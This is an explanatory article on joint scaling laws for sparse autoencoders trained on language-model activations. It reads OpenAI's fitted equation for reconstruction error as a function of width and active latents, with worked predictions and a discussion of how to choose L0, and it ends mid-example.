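# Joint scaling laws for sparse autoencoder width and active latents: the fitted equations and how to use them

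## Width, active latents and reconstruction loss in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity (activations) of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list, in the hope that single entries are easier to interpret than the raw numbers. The sum rarely matches the original exactly. A scaling law for sparse autoencoders is an equation, fitted to many trained autoencoders, that predicts how much error will remain. A joint scaling law predicts this error from both the width n, which is the length of the list, and k, the number of entries that may be active at a time. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024), from OpenAI, fits the best-known joint scaling law to activations from GPT-4.

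### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds its output to a running total that starts as the embedding, the token's initial vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. Its number of dimensions, d_model, is 768 in GPT-2 small and 3,584 in Google's Gemma 2 9B, and can reach tens of thousands in large models. Information passes between layers only through this stream, so it is a natural place to attach an autoencoder.

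The usual reason for making the list longer than the vector it describes is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions. But if most features are absent from most tokens, their directions can overlap with little interference, because two overlapping features seldom appear together. A list much longer than d_model can then, in principle, hold a separate entry for each feature.

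### Encoder, dictionary and decoder

Write x for the activation vector and x̂ ("x-hat") for its reconstruction. The autoencoder has two steps:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

The first line is the encoder. The matrix W_enc gives every entry a score for how strongly it seems to be present in x, and the function σ sets most of those scores to zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each entry's direction dᵢ by its value zᵢ and adds the results to a constant vector b. The directions d₁ to dₙ form the dictionary. Papers from Anthropic call the entries features. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses "latents" instead, to distinguish what the autoencoder has learned from whatever concepts the language model uses, and "latents" is the better word here.

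A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let x = (1.3, 1.5, 1.0), let b be zero, and let the dictionary hold six directions, each of length 1:

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0, 0.6, 0.8), (0.6, 0, 0.8)

Adding 2 times the fourth direction and 1 times the third gives x̂ = (1.2, 1.6, 1.0). The error vector is (0.1, −0.1, 0), with squared length 0.02. The squared length of x is 4.94, so the relative error is about 0.004. Four of the six latents stay at zero. With only one active latent, the fourth direction is still the best choice, but the reconstruction's third coordinate is then zero and the relative error rises to 0.21. The table gives the best possible result for this dictionary and for a shorter one with only the first three directions.

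| Relative squared error | 1 active latent | 2 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 dictionary entries | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 6 dictionary entries | 0.21 | 0.004 |

A longer dictionary and more active latents both reduce the error. In this contrived case, the longer dictionary also helps far more when two latents can be active.

The table uses the best combination, found by search, but a real autoencoder's encoder has to approximate it in a single pass. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) points out that the exact search is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Gao and colleagues measured part of the resulting loss by re-optimising the values of the active latents while holding the decoder and the choice of latents fixed, which noticeably improved the reconstruction. Scaling laws therefore describe the error of the encoder and dictionary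 together, which is somewhat higher than the lowest error the dictionary allows.

### Three ways of limiting the active latents

The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of non-zero latents per token. Researchers keep L0 low in three main ways, only some of which let them choose its value in advance.

The older method is an L1 penalty. Here σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative scores with zero and leaves positive ones alone, and training minimises

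‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The penalty adds λ to the loss for every unit of activation, so training turns off latents that reduce the reconstruction error by less than the penalty they add. The researcher chooses λ and can count the active latents only after training. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic used a version of this penalty with λ = 5 on Claude 3 Sonnet, and their three autoencoders averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token. Because the penalty grows with the size of each activation, it also pushes the activations of useful latents below the values that would reconstruct the input best. In the re-optimisation test just described, the values in ReLU autoencoders tended to go up, as expected if the penalty had been holding them down.

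A TopK encoder keeps the k largest scores and sets all others to zero, so L0 equals k, which the researcher chooses beforehand. Training minimises the squared error alone, with no penalty to shrink the activations. The drawback is that every token gets the same number of active latents, however much description it needs. Gao and colleagues, who brought TopK into work on sparse autoencoders, call this "likely suboptimal" and would rather constrain the average number of active latents per token.

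JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives each latent its own learned threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.7 stays 0.7 and a score of 0.4 becomes zero. The training loss adds λ for each active latent, however large its value, which avoids the shrinkage. A small change to a threshold usually leaves the number of active latents unchanged, so ordinary training provides no signal about which way to move the threshold. The method estimates that signal from scores close to the threshold.

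Standard JumpReLU training, like training with an L1 penalty, doesn't set L0 directly. To control it, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also trained autoencoders with a penalty on departures from a target L0. BatchTopK, described in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens, which fixes the average L0 but lets the number of active latents vary from token to token.

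Fitting a scaling law is easier with TopK because a researcher can compare the error across widths at exactly 128 active latents by setting k = 128 each time. With a penalty, L0 might be 113 at one width and 140 at the next, so the researcher must estimate the error at 128. Gao and colleagues had to interpolate in this way when they compared TopK with other methods at L0 = 128.

### Normalised MSE

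Raw squared error depends on the scale of the activations, which can differ by orders of magnitude between parts of a model. Papers therefore normalize the error, but they don't all divide it by the same quantity.

Gao and colleagues divide the reconstruction error by the error of a baseline that always predicts the mean activation. Lieberum and colleagues use the same ratio and call it "fraction of variance unexplained". The ratio is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one no better than the baseline. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) instead divide each token's squared error by the squared length of its activation vector, then average over tokens after trimming the extremes.

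The choice of denominator can change the normalised MSE considerably. If the mean activation in the toy example were (1, 1, 1), the squared distance from x to the mean would be 0.34. The two-latent reconstruction, with its error of 0.02, would then score 0.06 when divided by that distance and 0.004 when divided by the squared length of x. Over a dataset, the average squared distance to the mean equals the average squared length minus the squared length of the mean, so using the mean baseline never gives a lower normalised MSE. Two papers that use different denominators may therefore report values of 0.3 and 0.2 for equally good autoencoders.

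### Dead latents

Width counts every latent in the dictionary, including dead latents, which have stopped activating. No one can check that a latent will never activate again, so researchers use a cut-off. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not activate over a sample of 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues adopted the same figure. A short test window overstates the number of dead latents. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that counts within a single batch often mark latents for rare concepts as dead when those concepts just did not appear in the batch.

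Dead latents, which output zero on every input, tend to stay dead because their encoder weights receive no gradient, as *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains. With TopK, a latent can be dead even if it has positive scores, because it still outputs zero if it never ranks among the top k.

At large widths, many of the latents can be dead. Templeton and colleagues found about 2% of latents dead in their autoencoder with 1 million latents, 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million. Going from 4 million to 34 million multiplied the nominal width by eight but the number of working latents by only about 4.3. The dead latents would flatten a curve of error against nominal width in that range, for reasons unrelated to the activations. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports roughly 20% dead latents even in standard ReLU autoencoders with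 only about 4,000 entries.

Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents when they took no precautions. They then initialized each latent's encoder weights to align with its dictionary direction, and added a second loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. With these changes, only 7% of the latents were dead in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million. Without measures like these, n in a scaling law overstates the number of latents the autoencoder actually uses.

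### Power laws, exponents and floors

Hold k fixed, train autoencoders of several widths, and the error tends to fall along a power law:

L(n) = A · n^(−α)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log A − α log n. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes this is a straight line with a slope of −α. The constant A sets its height. The width exponent α sets how steeply it falls. Dividing every loss by the same constant moves the line up or down without changing its slope, so exponents are often easier to compare between papers than the losses themselves. (The protection is incomplete for a ratio computed token by token, which also changes how much each token counts.)

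OpenAI's law gives a width exponent of about 0.18 at k = 50. With that exponent, doubling the width multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.18), or 0.883, a cut of about 12%. Ten times the width cuts the loss by 34%, and halving the loss takes about 47 times the width. Because a power law depends only on ratios, going from 16,000 latents to 32,000 cuts the loss by the same percentage as going from 8 million to 16 million, though the second step adds 500 times as many latents.

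Many fits add a constant:

L(n) = A · n^(−α) + B

B is the loss floor, the part of the error that no amount of width removes at the given k. The rest, A · n^(−α), is the reducible loss, and the 12% per doubling now applies only to that part. Suppose the total error starts at 0.40, half of it reducible and half floor, with α still at 0.18:

| Width, relative to start | Reducible loss | Total loss | Cut in total loss from the next doubling |
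|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 5.9% |
| 16 | 0.121 | 0.321 | 4.4% |
| 256 | 0.074 | 0.274 | 3.2% |
| 4,096 | 0.045 | 0.245 | 2.1% |

On logarithmic axes, the line bends and levels out towards 0.20. Its slope is −α times the reducible share of the total loss, so here it starts at −0.09 and flattens to about −0.03 by the last row. The bend is so gentle that three or four closely spaced widths would look like a straight line, and fitting a pure power law to them would give an exponent of half the true value or less. Zaher and colleagues make the same point about their own fits without a floor, though there is some dispute about whether a given set of autoencoders really shows a floor.

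### Two quantities to raise

A researcher can use a curve at fixed k to predict how much more width will reduce the loss, but not whether raising k would reduce it further. In the toy example, starting from three entries and one active latent, doubling the dictionary and doubling the number of active latents reduced the loss by almost the same amount (0.21 and 0.20, respectively), but there is no reason to expect such a tie in a real model. A joint law replaces A, α and B with functions of k, A(k), α(k) and B(k), so that one equation covers the whole grid of widths and sparsity levels.

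Raising width and raising the number of active latents also have different drawbacks. More width means a larger autoencoder to train and more latents to keep alive. More active latents mean that a person has more to interpret on every token, and if k approaches d_model the reconstruction becomes trivial, which is why Gao and colleagues restrict their law to small k. The lowest error also doesn't identify the right k, which matters because *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an autoencoder with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features. The joint law can still be used to estimate how much error should remain at a given n and k, and which of the two is worth raising from there.

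## Reading OpenAI's fitted equation

Gao and colleagues summarise their GPT-4 autoencoders in one equation with six fitted coefficients. They call the first coefficient α. With that letter changed to a₀, which keeps α free for the width exponent, the equation is

L(n, k) = exp(a₀ + βk ln k + βn ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

Here L is the normalised MSE. The first exponential is the reducible loss and the second is the loss floor. The fitted values are:

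| a₀ | βk | βn | γ | ζ | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0.26 | −0.017 | −0.042 | −1.32 | −0.085 |

Gao and colleagues' June 2024 preprint and their 2025 ICLR paper have the same six values. Neither version gives a base for "log", but the logarithms have to be natural. Base-10 logarithms would give every autoencoder in the published chart a loss above 0.75, and the labels on the chart's loss axis are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6.

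### The autoencoders behind the fit

The activations come from the residual stream of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the network. Gao and colleagues wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not yet specialised for predicting the next token. They took each activation vector just after the layernorm, which re-centres and rescales it. They then subtracted the average of the vector's own coordinates and scaled the result to length 1.

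Scaling every activation vector to length 1 gives each token the same weight in the error. Without it, a few tokens could dominate. In most layers of GPT-2 small, for example, the vector for the first token of a text is more than ten times as long as the vectors for later tokens. The scaling also makes the choice of denominator matter less. The baseline that always predicts the mean activation has a constant error, equal to 1 minus the squared length of that mean. Dividing by the squared length of each activation instead of by this baseline error would multiply all the losses by that constant, which would shift a₀ and ζ by the same amount and leave the other four coefficients unchanged.

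All the autoencoders in the joint fit use TopK, with k set to 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512. The paper doesn't list their widths. The chart's width axis is labeled only at 10,000 and 100,000, so the plotted autoencoders must all have between 1,000 and 1 million latents.

Gao and colleagues trained each autoencoder to convergence, meaning until the loss stopped improving by more than a small tolerance. The equation therefore estimates the lowest error their training method can reach at a given n and k, regardless of how much compute training takes. They also fitted a law for the best loss at a fixed compute budget, but they call that approach "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders, because a wider dictionary reaches a low error more easily and researchers want the latents rather than the reconstruction.

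### From six coefficients to three functions of k

The equation is hard to read as published because n and k appear together inside an exponential. Collecting the terms that contain ln n helps. The first exponent becomes

a₀ + βk ln k + (βn + γ ln k) ln n

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the reducible loss is

exp(a₀ + βk ln k) × exp((βn + γ ln k) ln n)

Since exp(c ln n) is the same as n^c, the second factor is n raised to the power βn + γ ln k. For any fixed k that is an ordinary power law in width. Zaher and colleagues write the law in this form too:

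L(n, k) = A(k) · n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

A(k) = exp(a₀ + βk ln k) = 0.607 · k^0.26

α(k) = −(βn + γ ln k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k

B(k) = exp(ζ + η ln k) = 0.267 · k^(−0.085)

This is the same equation, rearranged. The table gives the three functions at the five values of k for which Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders, and at k = 50, which Zaher and colleagues use for comparisons. These numbers aren't in OpenAI's paper, but they follow from the coefficients.

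| k | A(k) | Width exponent α(k) | Floor B(k) | Cut in reducible loss per doubling of width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.49 | 0.163 | 0.199 | 10.7% |
| 50 | 1.68 | 0.181 | 0.192 | 11.8% |
| 64 | 1.79 | 0.192 | 0.188 | 12.4% |
| 128 | 2.14 | 0.221 | 0.177 | 14.2% |
| 256 | 2.56 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 15.9% |
| 512 | 3.07 | 0.279 | 0.157 | 17.6% |

On logarithmic axes, the line for the reducible loss is steeper at larger k.

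### What each coefficient does

**γ, the interaction term,** changes the width exponent, α(k), as k changes. Each doubling of k adds 0.042 × ln 2, or 0.029, to the exponent, which rises by about 70% between k = 32 and k = 512. According to Gao and colleagues, a negative γ means the loss falls more steeply with width when k is larger.

**βn** is the part of the width exponent that does not depend on k, and it is small. The interaction term contributes 0.146 of the total exponent of 0.163 at k = 32 and 0.262 of 0.279 at k = 512, or roughly nine tenths in both cases.

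It would be easy to read too much into that fraction. βn is the exponent at k = 1, where ln k is zero, and no autoencoder in the fit has k anywhere near 1. The same function can be written as

α(k) = 0.163 + 0.042 ln(k/32)

In this version the constant is large and the interaction looks like a correction to it, but every prediction is the same. However it is written, the fit establishes an exponent of 0.163 at the smallest k and 0.279 at the largest.

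**βk** invites a worse mistake. It is positive, which seems to mean that allowing more active latents increases the error. But βk is the effect of k at a width of one latent. At any other width, the effect of k on the logarithm of the reducible loss is βk + γ ln n, and this turns negative once n passes about 490. Every autoencoder on the chart is wider than that. (A(k) grows with k in the table for the same reason: it is the height of the line extended back to n = 1.)

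**a₀** sets the overall height of the reducible loss. Its exponential, 0.607, is the reducible loss at n = 1 and k = 1, which is of no practical interest. Similarly, **ζ** sets the overall height of the floor, and its exponential, 0.267, would be the floor at k = 1.

**η** sets how quickly the floor falls as k rises. Each doubling of k lowers the floor by 5.7%, so going from 32 to 512 active latents lowers it from 0.199 to 0.157. The floor does not depend on width. Gao and colleagues had not expected to need a floor, but they added it because the fit was substantially worse without it.

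### A worked prediction

Take an autoencoder with 131,072 latents (2 to the power 17) and k = 32. The logarithms are

ln k = 3.466

ln n = 11.784

ln k × ln n = 40.84

The exponent for the reducible loss is then

−0.50 + (0.26 × 3.466) − (0.017 × 11.784) − (0.042 × 40.84)

= −0.500 + 0.901 − 0.200 − 1.715

= −1.514

and exp(−1.514) is 0.220. For the floor, the exponent is −1.32 − (0.085 × 3.466) = −1.615, and exp(−1.615) is 0.199. The predicted normalised MSE is

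0.220 + 0.199 = 0.419

The rearranged form gives the same answer. A(32) is 1.493 and 131,072 to the power −0.1626 is 0.1473, so their product is 0.220. Four digits of α are worth keeping here because the exponent acts on a large number.

Almost half of the predicted error is a floor that extra width doesn't lower. Doubling the width to 262,144 would cut the reducible part by 10.7%, to 0.196, but the total by only 5.6%, to 0.395.

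The equation also runs backwards. To find the width needed for a target loss, subtract the floor and solve for n:

n = (A(k) / (L − B(k)))^(1/α(k))

For a loss of 0.30 at k = 32, this gives about 15.7 million latents, or 120 times the width in the example. No width would bring the predicted loss below 0.199 at this k.

### How much the rounding matters

The published coefficients have two or three significant digits, and some multiply large numbers. A coefficient printed as −0.042 could be anything from −0.0415 to −0.0425. The table shows how far each coefficient's rounding could move the prediction of 0.419.

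| Coefficient | Largest rounding error | Multiplied by | Largest shift in the predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 0.005 | 1 | 0.0011 |
| βk | 0.005 | 3.466 | 0.0038 |
| βn | 0.0005 | 11.784 | 0.0013 |
| γ | 0.0005 | 40.84 | 0.0045 |
| ζ | 0.005 | 1 | 0.0010 |
| η | 0.0005 | 3.466 | 0.0003 |

In the unlikely case that all six errors push the loss in the same direction, it could be anywhere from 0.407 to 0.431. If the errors are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, the standard deviation of the prediction is about 0.004. So 0.42 is a fair summary, and the third decimal place is useful only for checking arithmetic.

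Rounding any further introduces a significant error. Dropping one digit from γ, to −0.04, raises the calculated reducible loss in the example from 0.220 to 0.239, an error of more than 8%.

Solving the equation for width is much less reliable than using it to predict loss. The width needed for a loss of 0.30 came out at 15.7 million, but coefficients that round to the published ones could give anything from about 10 million to 25 million. Loss changes so slowly with width that a small error in the loss corresponds to a large error in the width.

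These ranges account only for rounding. The uncertainty of the fit itself may well be larger, but readers can't calculate it from the paper because Gao and colleagues give no standard errors for the coefficients.

### Where the bilinear form comes from

The four terms in the first exponential have a precedent in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas et al., 2022), which studied mixture-of-experts models. In these models, some layers exist in several versions, called experts, and each token normally passes through only one of them. Designers can enlarge such a model by increasing N, the number of parameters that any one token uses, or E, the number of experts.

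Clark and colleagues started with the simplest assumption, that the loss follows a separate power law in each:

log L = a log N + b log E + d

With this equation, doubling the number of experts cuts the loss by the same percentage in a small model as in a large one. Their experiments didn't bear that out. They trained 168 models, covering six sizes, three methods of assigning tokens to experts, and up to 512 experts. When they fitted b separately for each model size, it changed with size, roughly in a straight line against log N. They therefore added a product of the two logarithms:

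log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

This equation is bilinear in the logarithms, so when either variable is fixed, log L is a straight line in the log of the other, with a slope that depends on the fixed value. The extra term reduced the typical error in log L on models left out of the fit from 0.008–0.009 to about 0.006.

With N and E replaced by n and k, the right-hand side is the exponent in OpenAI's reducible loss. Gao and colleagues cite the earlier paper for its "bilinear fit". The case for the form is empirical in both papers. It is about the simplest equation in which the slope for one variable can depend on the other, and no theory guarantees straight lines outside the fitted range.

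The interaction has opposite signs in the two settings. Clark and colleagues found c between 0.009 and 0.012, so extra experts help less as the model gets larger. In OpenAI's fit, extra width helps more as k gets larger. Clark and colleagues use base-10 logarithms, so converting c to the units of OpenAI's equation divides it by ln 10, or 2.303, and leaves the slopes a and b unchanged. The converted c is about 0.004 to 0.005, while OpenAI's γ is −0.042, so the interaction between width and k is roughly ten times as strong as the one between model size and experts.

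Both groups also found that a purely bilinear equation missed some curvature. Clark and colleagues replaced E with a quantity that levels off when there are very few or very many experts, while Gao and colleagues kept n unchanged and added the floor. Each version has six parameters.

### Where the equation applies

Gao and colleagues restrict the law to small k, but the equation doesn't include that limit. At k = 10,000 it still gives a floor of 0.12, even though a suitable dictionary could reconstruct a 10,000-dimensional activation exactly with that many active latents.

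In OpenAI's experiments on GPT-2 small, where d_model is 768, autoencoders with k = 256, and especially k = 512, began to learn latents that are active on a large share of tokens, as if they were just finding the few hundred directions that explain most of the variance. Many of the trends between k and reconstruction error also bent at around these values of k. At k = 512 the error became much less sensitive to width, whereas the GPT-4 equation has its steepest width exponent there. The GPT-4 fit includes k = 512. OpenAI hasn't published d_model for GPT-4, but it is presumably many times 768, which would make 512 a small k for that model. When applying the equation to a smaller model, it helps to consider k as a fraction of d_model before trusting the lower rows of the exponent table, where k is largest.

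The most important omission at the wide end is OpenAI's largest autoencoder, which has 16 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. Gao and colleagues didn't have enough compute to train it to convergence, so they couldn't include it in a consistent series with the others. Leaving it out was sensible, because an autoencoder that stops training early has a higher error than its width would eventually allow, and adding one at the far right of the chart would make the curve look flatter than it is. However, this leaves the equation without a converged autoencoder to support it at that scale. Its predicted loss of about 0.30 for 16 million latents at k = 32, two thirds of which is the floor, is an extrapolation well beyond the fitted widths.

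The coefficients also apply to only one model and one layer. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same error at k = 32, and that their width exponents are lower. Zaher and colleagues refitted a version of the law at every layer of two Gemma 2 models and found that the exponent varies considerably with depth. All of OpenAI's experiments used passages of 64 tokens. Tokens later in a passage proved harder to reconstruct, so the equation would probably underestimate the error on longer texts. The coefficients don't carry over to other kinds of autoencoder either, since at 128 active latents the error of TopK autoencoders falls faster with width than that of ReLU autoencoders.

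Other fits of the equation have given quite different coefficients. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fits an extended version to TopK autoencoders with about 16,000 to 65,000 latents, adding two terms for using only the first part of a reordered dictionary. Its coefficient on log n is 0.19 and its interaction between n and k is 0.02, both positive where OpenAI's are negative. The added terms may account for some of the effect of width, so comparing individual coefficients is risky, as is using OpenAI's values in a new setting. The general pattern may carry over better than the specific values. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which applies autoencoders to vectors that represent whole texts, the width exponent ranges from 0.12 to 0.18 and increases with k, as it does in OpenAI's fit.

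## Working out what more active latents buy

At any fixed k, OpenAI's equation is a power law in width plus a floor. Collecting the terms that contain ln k gives the opposite view, with k as the variable and the width held fixed:

L(n, k) = 0.607 · n^(−0.017) · k^(0.26 − 0.042 ln n) + 0.267 · k^(−0.085)

The first term is the reducible loss, and its exponent on k depends on the width. The exponent is 0.26 − (0.042 × 11.78), or about −0.23, at 131,072 latents and about −0.44 at 16.8 million. Extra active latents therefore help more in a wide dictionary, and the same interaction makes extra width help more at large k. The floor falls much more slowly, by about 6% per doubling of k at every width.

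Below about 490 latents, the exponent on k is positive, so the reducible loss rises with k. The floor still falls as k increases, so at k = 32 the total loss rises with k only below about 250 latents. Both widths are well outside the fitted range, so neither reversal matters in practice.

### Diminishing returns at a fixed width

The table gives the predictions for an autoencoder with 131,072 latents. The last two columns compare each row with the one above it. (Rounding explains why the two parts don't always add up to the total.)

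| k | Reducible loss | Floor | Total loss | Cut in total loss | Cut per added latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.419 | | |
| 64 | 0.187 | 0.188 | 0.374 | 0.044 (10.6%) | 0.0014 |
| 128 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.336 | 0.039 (10.4%) | 0.0006 |
| 256 | 0.135 | 0.167 | 0.302 | 0.034 (10.1%) | 0.0003 |
| 512 | 0.115 | 0.157 | 0.272 | 0.030 (9.9%) | 0.0001 |

Each doubling of the number of active latents cuts the loss by about a tenth, but adds twice as many latents as the doubling before. On average, each of the 32 latents added in the first doubling lowers the loss about twelve times as much as each of the 256 added in the last. Roughly three quarters of the first doubling's improvement comes from the reducible loss and the rest from the floor.

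Doubling the width reduces the total loss less than doubling k does throughout this table. It cuts the loss by 5.6% at k = 32 and by 7.1% at k = 256. However, the comparison makes increasing k look better than it is, because it ignores how many latents a person has to interpret on each token. Going from 32 to 64 active latents doubles that number, while adding 131,072 dictionary entries leaves it unchanged.

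### How much width a larger k is worth

To convert k into width, take the loss at the larger k, subtract the floor at the smaller one, and solve for n. For k = 64 at 131,072 latents the loss is 0.3745. The floor at k = 32 is 0.1990, which leaves 0.1755 of reducible loss, so

n = (1.4934 / 0.1755)^(1/0.16256) ≈ 525,000

An autoencoder with k = 32 thus needs four times the width to match one with k = 64. The same calculation for the other values of k gives:

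| k at 131,072 latents | Predicted loss | Width needed at k = 32 | Multiple of the original width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.374 | 525,000 | 4 |
| 128 | 0.336 | 2.4 million | 19 |
| 256 | 0.302 | 14 million | 108 |
| 512 | 0.272 | 117 million | about 900 |

The required width grows so quickly because widening the autoencoder doesn't lower the loss floor, which is 0.199 at k = 32. Matching a loss of 0.272 requires cutting the reducible part of the loss to 0.073, a third of its starting value, and that part shrinks with width at an exponent of only 0.16.

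The width increase that matches a given increase in k also depends on the starting width. Raising k from 32 to 64 has the same effect as multiplying the width by 2.4 at 16,384 latents and by 5.8 at 524,288.

The chart of OpenAI's data covers k from 32 to 512 and widths below 1 million, so the five losses at 131,072 latents and the match at 525,000 are interpolations. The matches at 2.4 million and above and the exponent of −0.44 at 16.8 million are extrapolations. The limit of 0.199 extrapolates furthest, because it describes infinite width and assumes that the fitted floor is real.

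Rounding in the published coefficients causes less error here than when solving for the width that gives a stated loss, because most of the rounding errors affect both sides of the match. In the worst case, rounding changes the 525,000 by about 6% and the 2.4 million by about 14%.

### Dense latents when k approaches d_model

The dense latents in OpenAI's GPT-2 small autoencoders at k = 256 and k = 512 (a third and two thirds of d_model) resemble principal components, the directions that explain the most variance. With so many active latents allowed per token, keeping such directions active on most tokens can reconstruct activations about as well as a sparse solution.

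To detect these solutions, Gao and colleagues took the 768 most active latents in each autoencoder, averaged the share of tokens on which each was active, and divided by k. The result reaches its maximum, 1/768, when those latents account for all the activity. At k = 512 the latents were also noticeably harder to interpret.

Narrow dictionaries make the problem worse because the average latent is active on a fraction k/n of tokens. That fraction is 25% with k = 512 and n = 2,048 latents, compared with 0.02% with k = 32 and n = 131,072.

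At still higher values, k may no longer equal the number of active latents. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, another model with 768 dimensions. Exactly k latents were active for k between 20 and 320, but at k = 640 often fewer were, presumably because too few latents had positive scores. For a model of this size, it would be prudent not to use a joint law above about k = 128, even though OpenAI's GPT-4 fit extends to 512.

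### Changing k after training

The k in the law is the k used in training. Every point in OpenAI's fit is a separate autoencoder, trained from the start at its own k. The law doesn't predict the result of training at one k and then keeping more or fewer latents at test time.

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with one k and evaluated them with another, k′. The reconstruction improved steadily as k′ rose towards the training value, a property they call a progressive code. It continued to improve just above k and then became substantially worse, although the language model's predictions worsened less. The law predicts a 10.6% lower loss for a new autoencoder trained at k = 64 instead of 32. That prediction does not apply to an existing autoencoder switched from 32 to 64, whose reconstruction could be much worse than predicted.

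The paper's remedy, Multi-TopK, adds a second reconstruction loss at a larger k during training. The sum L(k) + L(4k)/8 was enough to give a progressive code at every k′. With k = 32, for example, this adds a loss at k = 128 with an eighth of the weight. Multi-TopK slightly increased the error at the original k.

Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, extended the idea by averaging the loss over every k from 1 to 128. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, their single autoencoder matched or beat TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders trained separately at k = 32, 64 and 128. Using only every eighth value of k in the loss worked just as well. They trained on 1 billion tokens and not to convergence, so finding no penalty at the training k doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's result.

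They also found a reason why ordinary autoencoders do poorly when k is lowered at test time. As k fell from 128 to 32, many more latents in TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders were active less than once in 100,000 tokens, so lowering k in effect also makes the dictionary narrower.

*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a post about toy autoencoders, compares lowering k after training with training at the lower k from the start. The artificial data had 20 features, about five of them active at a time. An autoencoder trained at k = 5 and cut to k = 4 had a mean squared error of 0.53, against 0.42 for one trained at k = 4. So a law fitted to separately trained autoencoders will tend to underestimate the error of one whose k was lowered after training. Despite its higher error, only the autoencoder trained at k = 5 had learned all 20 features correctly.

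### Why the loss cannot choose k

At every width in OpenAI's chart, the predicted loss falls as k rises, so minimising it means choosing the largest k allowed. Looking for an elbow in the curve doesn't help choose k either, because the total loss at 131,072 latents is almost a straight line on logarithmic axes, with a slope of −0.16 at k = 32 and −0.15 at k = 512. An apparent elbow on ordinary axes would depend mostly on how far the chart extends.

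Losses are hard to compare across widths for a different reason, because a wider dictionary is a looser information bottleneck. Gao and colleagues give the extreme example of a dictionary with infinitely many latents, where k = 1 is enough for perfect reconstruction because every activation has a latent pointing in almost exactly its direction. We would learn nothing about the structure of the activations from such a dictionary.

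Specifying which 32 of 131,072 latents are active takes about 426 bits, a rough measure of the bottleneck. Doubling k raises this to 792 bits, while widening the dictionary to 525,000 latents at k = 32 raises it only to 490. Both changes give the same predicted loss, so the wider dictionary is better for anyone who wants the shortest description, especially since a larger k also means recording more activation values. However, *Sparse but Wrong* points out that description-length comparisons require autoencoders with nearly equal reconstruction error, so they can't be used to choose k at a given width, where the error changes with k.

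OpenAI's other measures of quality don't agree on k. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues tested three things:

- **Probes.** For each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, they found the single latent that best predicted the answer. The scores improved as k rose, then got worse.
- **Explanations.** An automated method described each latent by the short token patterns that activate it. These descriptions generally worked best with small k and large n.
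- **Ablations.** They removed latents one at a time and measured how widely the effects spread across the model's output. Larger k gave more concentrated effects, until the trend reversed at k = 512.

A researcher who wants simple explanations would therefore choose a smaller k than one who wants latents with focused effects. Similar conflicts arise in applied work. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses small autoencoders to select control variables for estimating causal effects from text. For k between 8 and 64, smaller values generally reduced the error of the estimates and retained more data, but larger values improved the coverage of their confidence intervals.

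### The case for a correct L0

David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that when L0 is set below that value, a wrong dictionary gets lower reconstruction error than the correct one. If an autoencoder can activate fewer latents than there are features present, it can reduce its error by blending features that tend to occur together.

A two-feature example from their proof shows why. The features are perpendicular, each has strength 1 when present, and only one latent may be active. The first feature appears alone on 40% of inputs, both appear on 40%, and neither appears on 20%. The correct dictionary has one latent for each feature. It reconstructs the input perfectly when only the first feature is present. When both are present, it misses one, which gives an error of 1 on those inputs and an average error of 0.4 overall.

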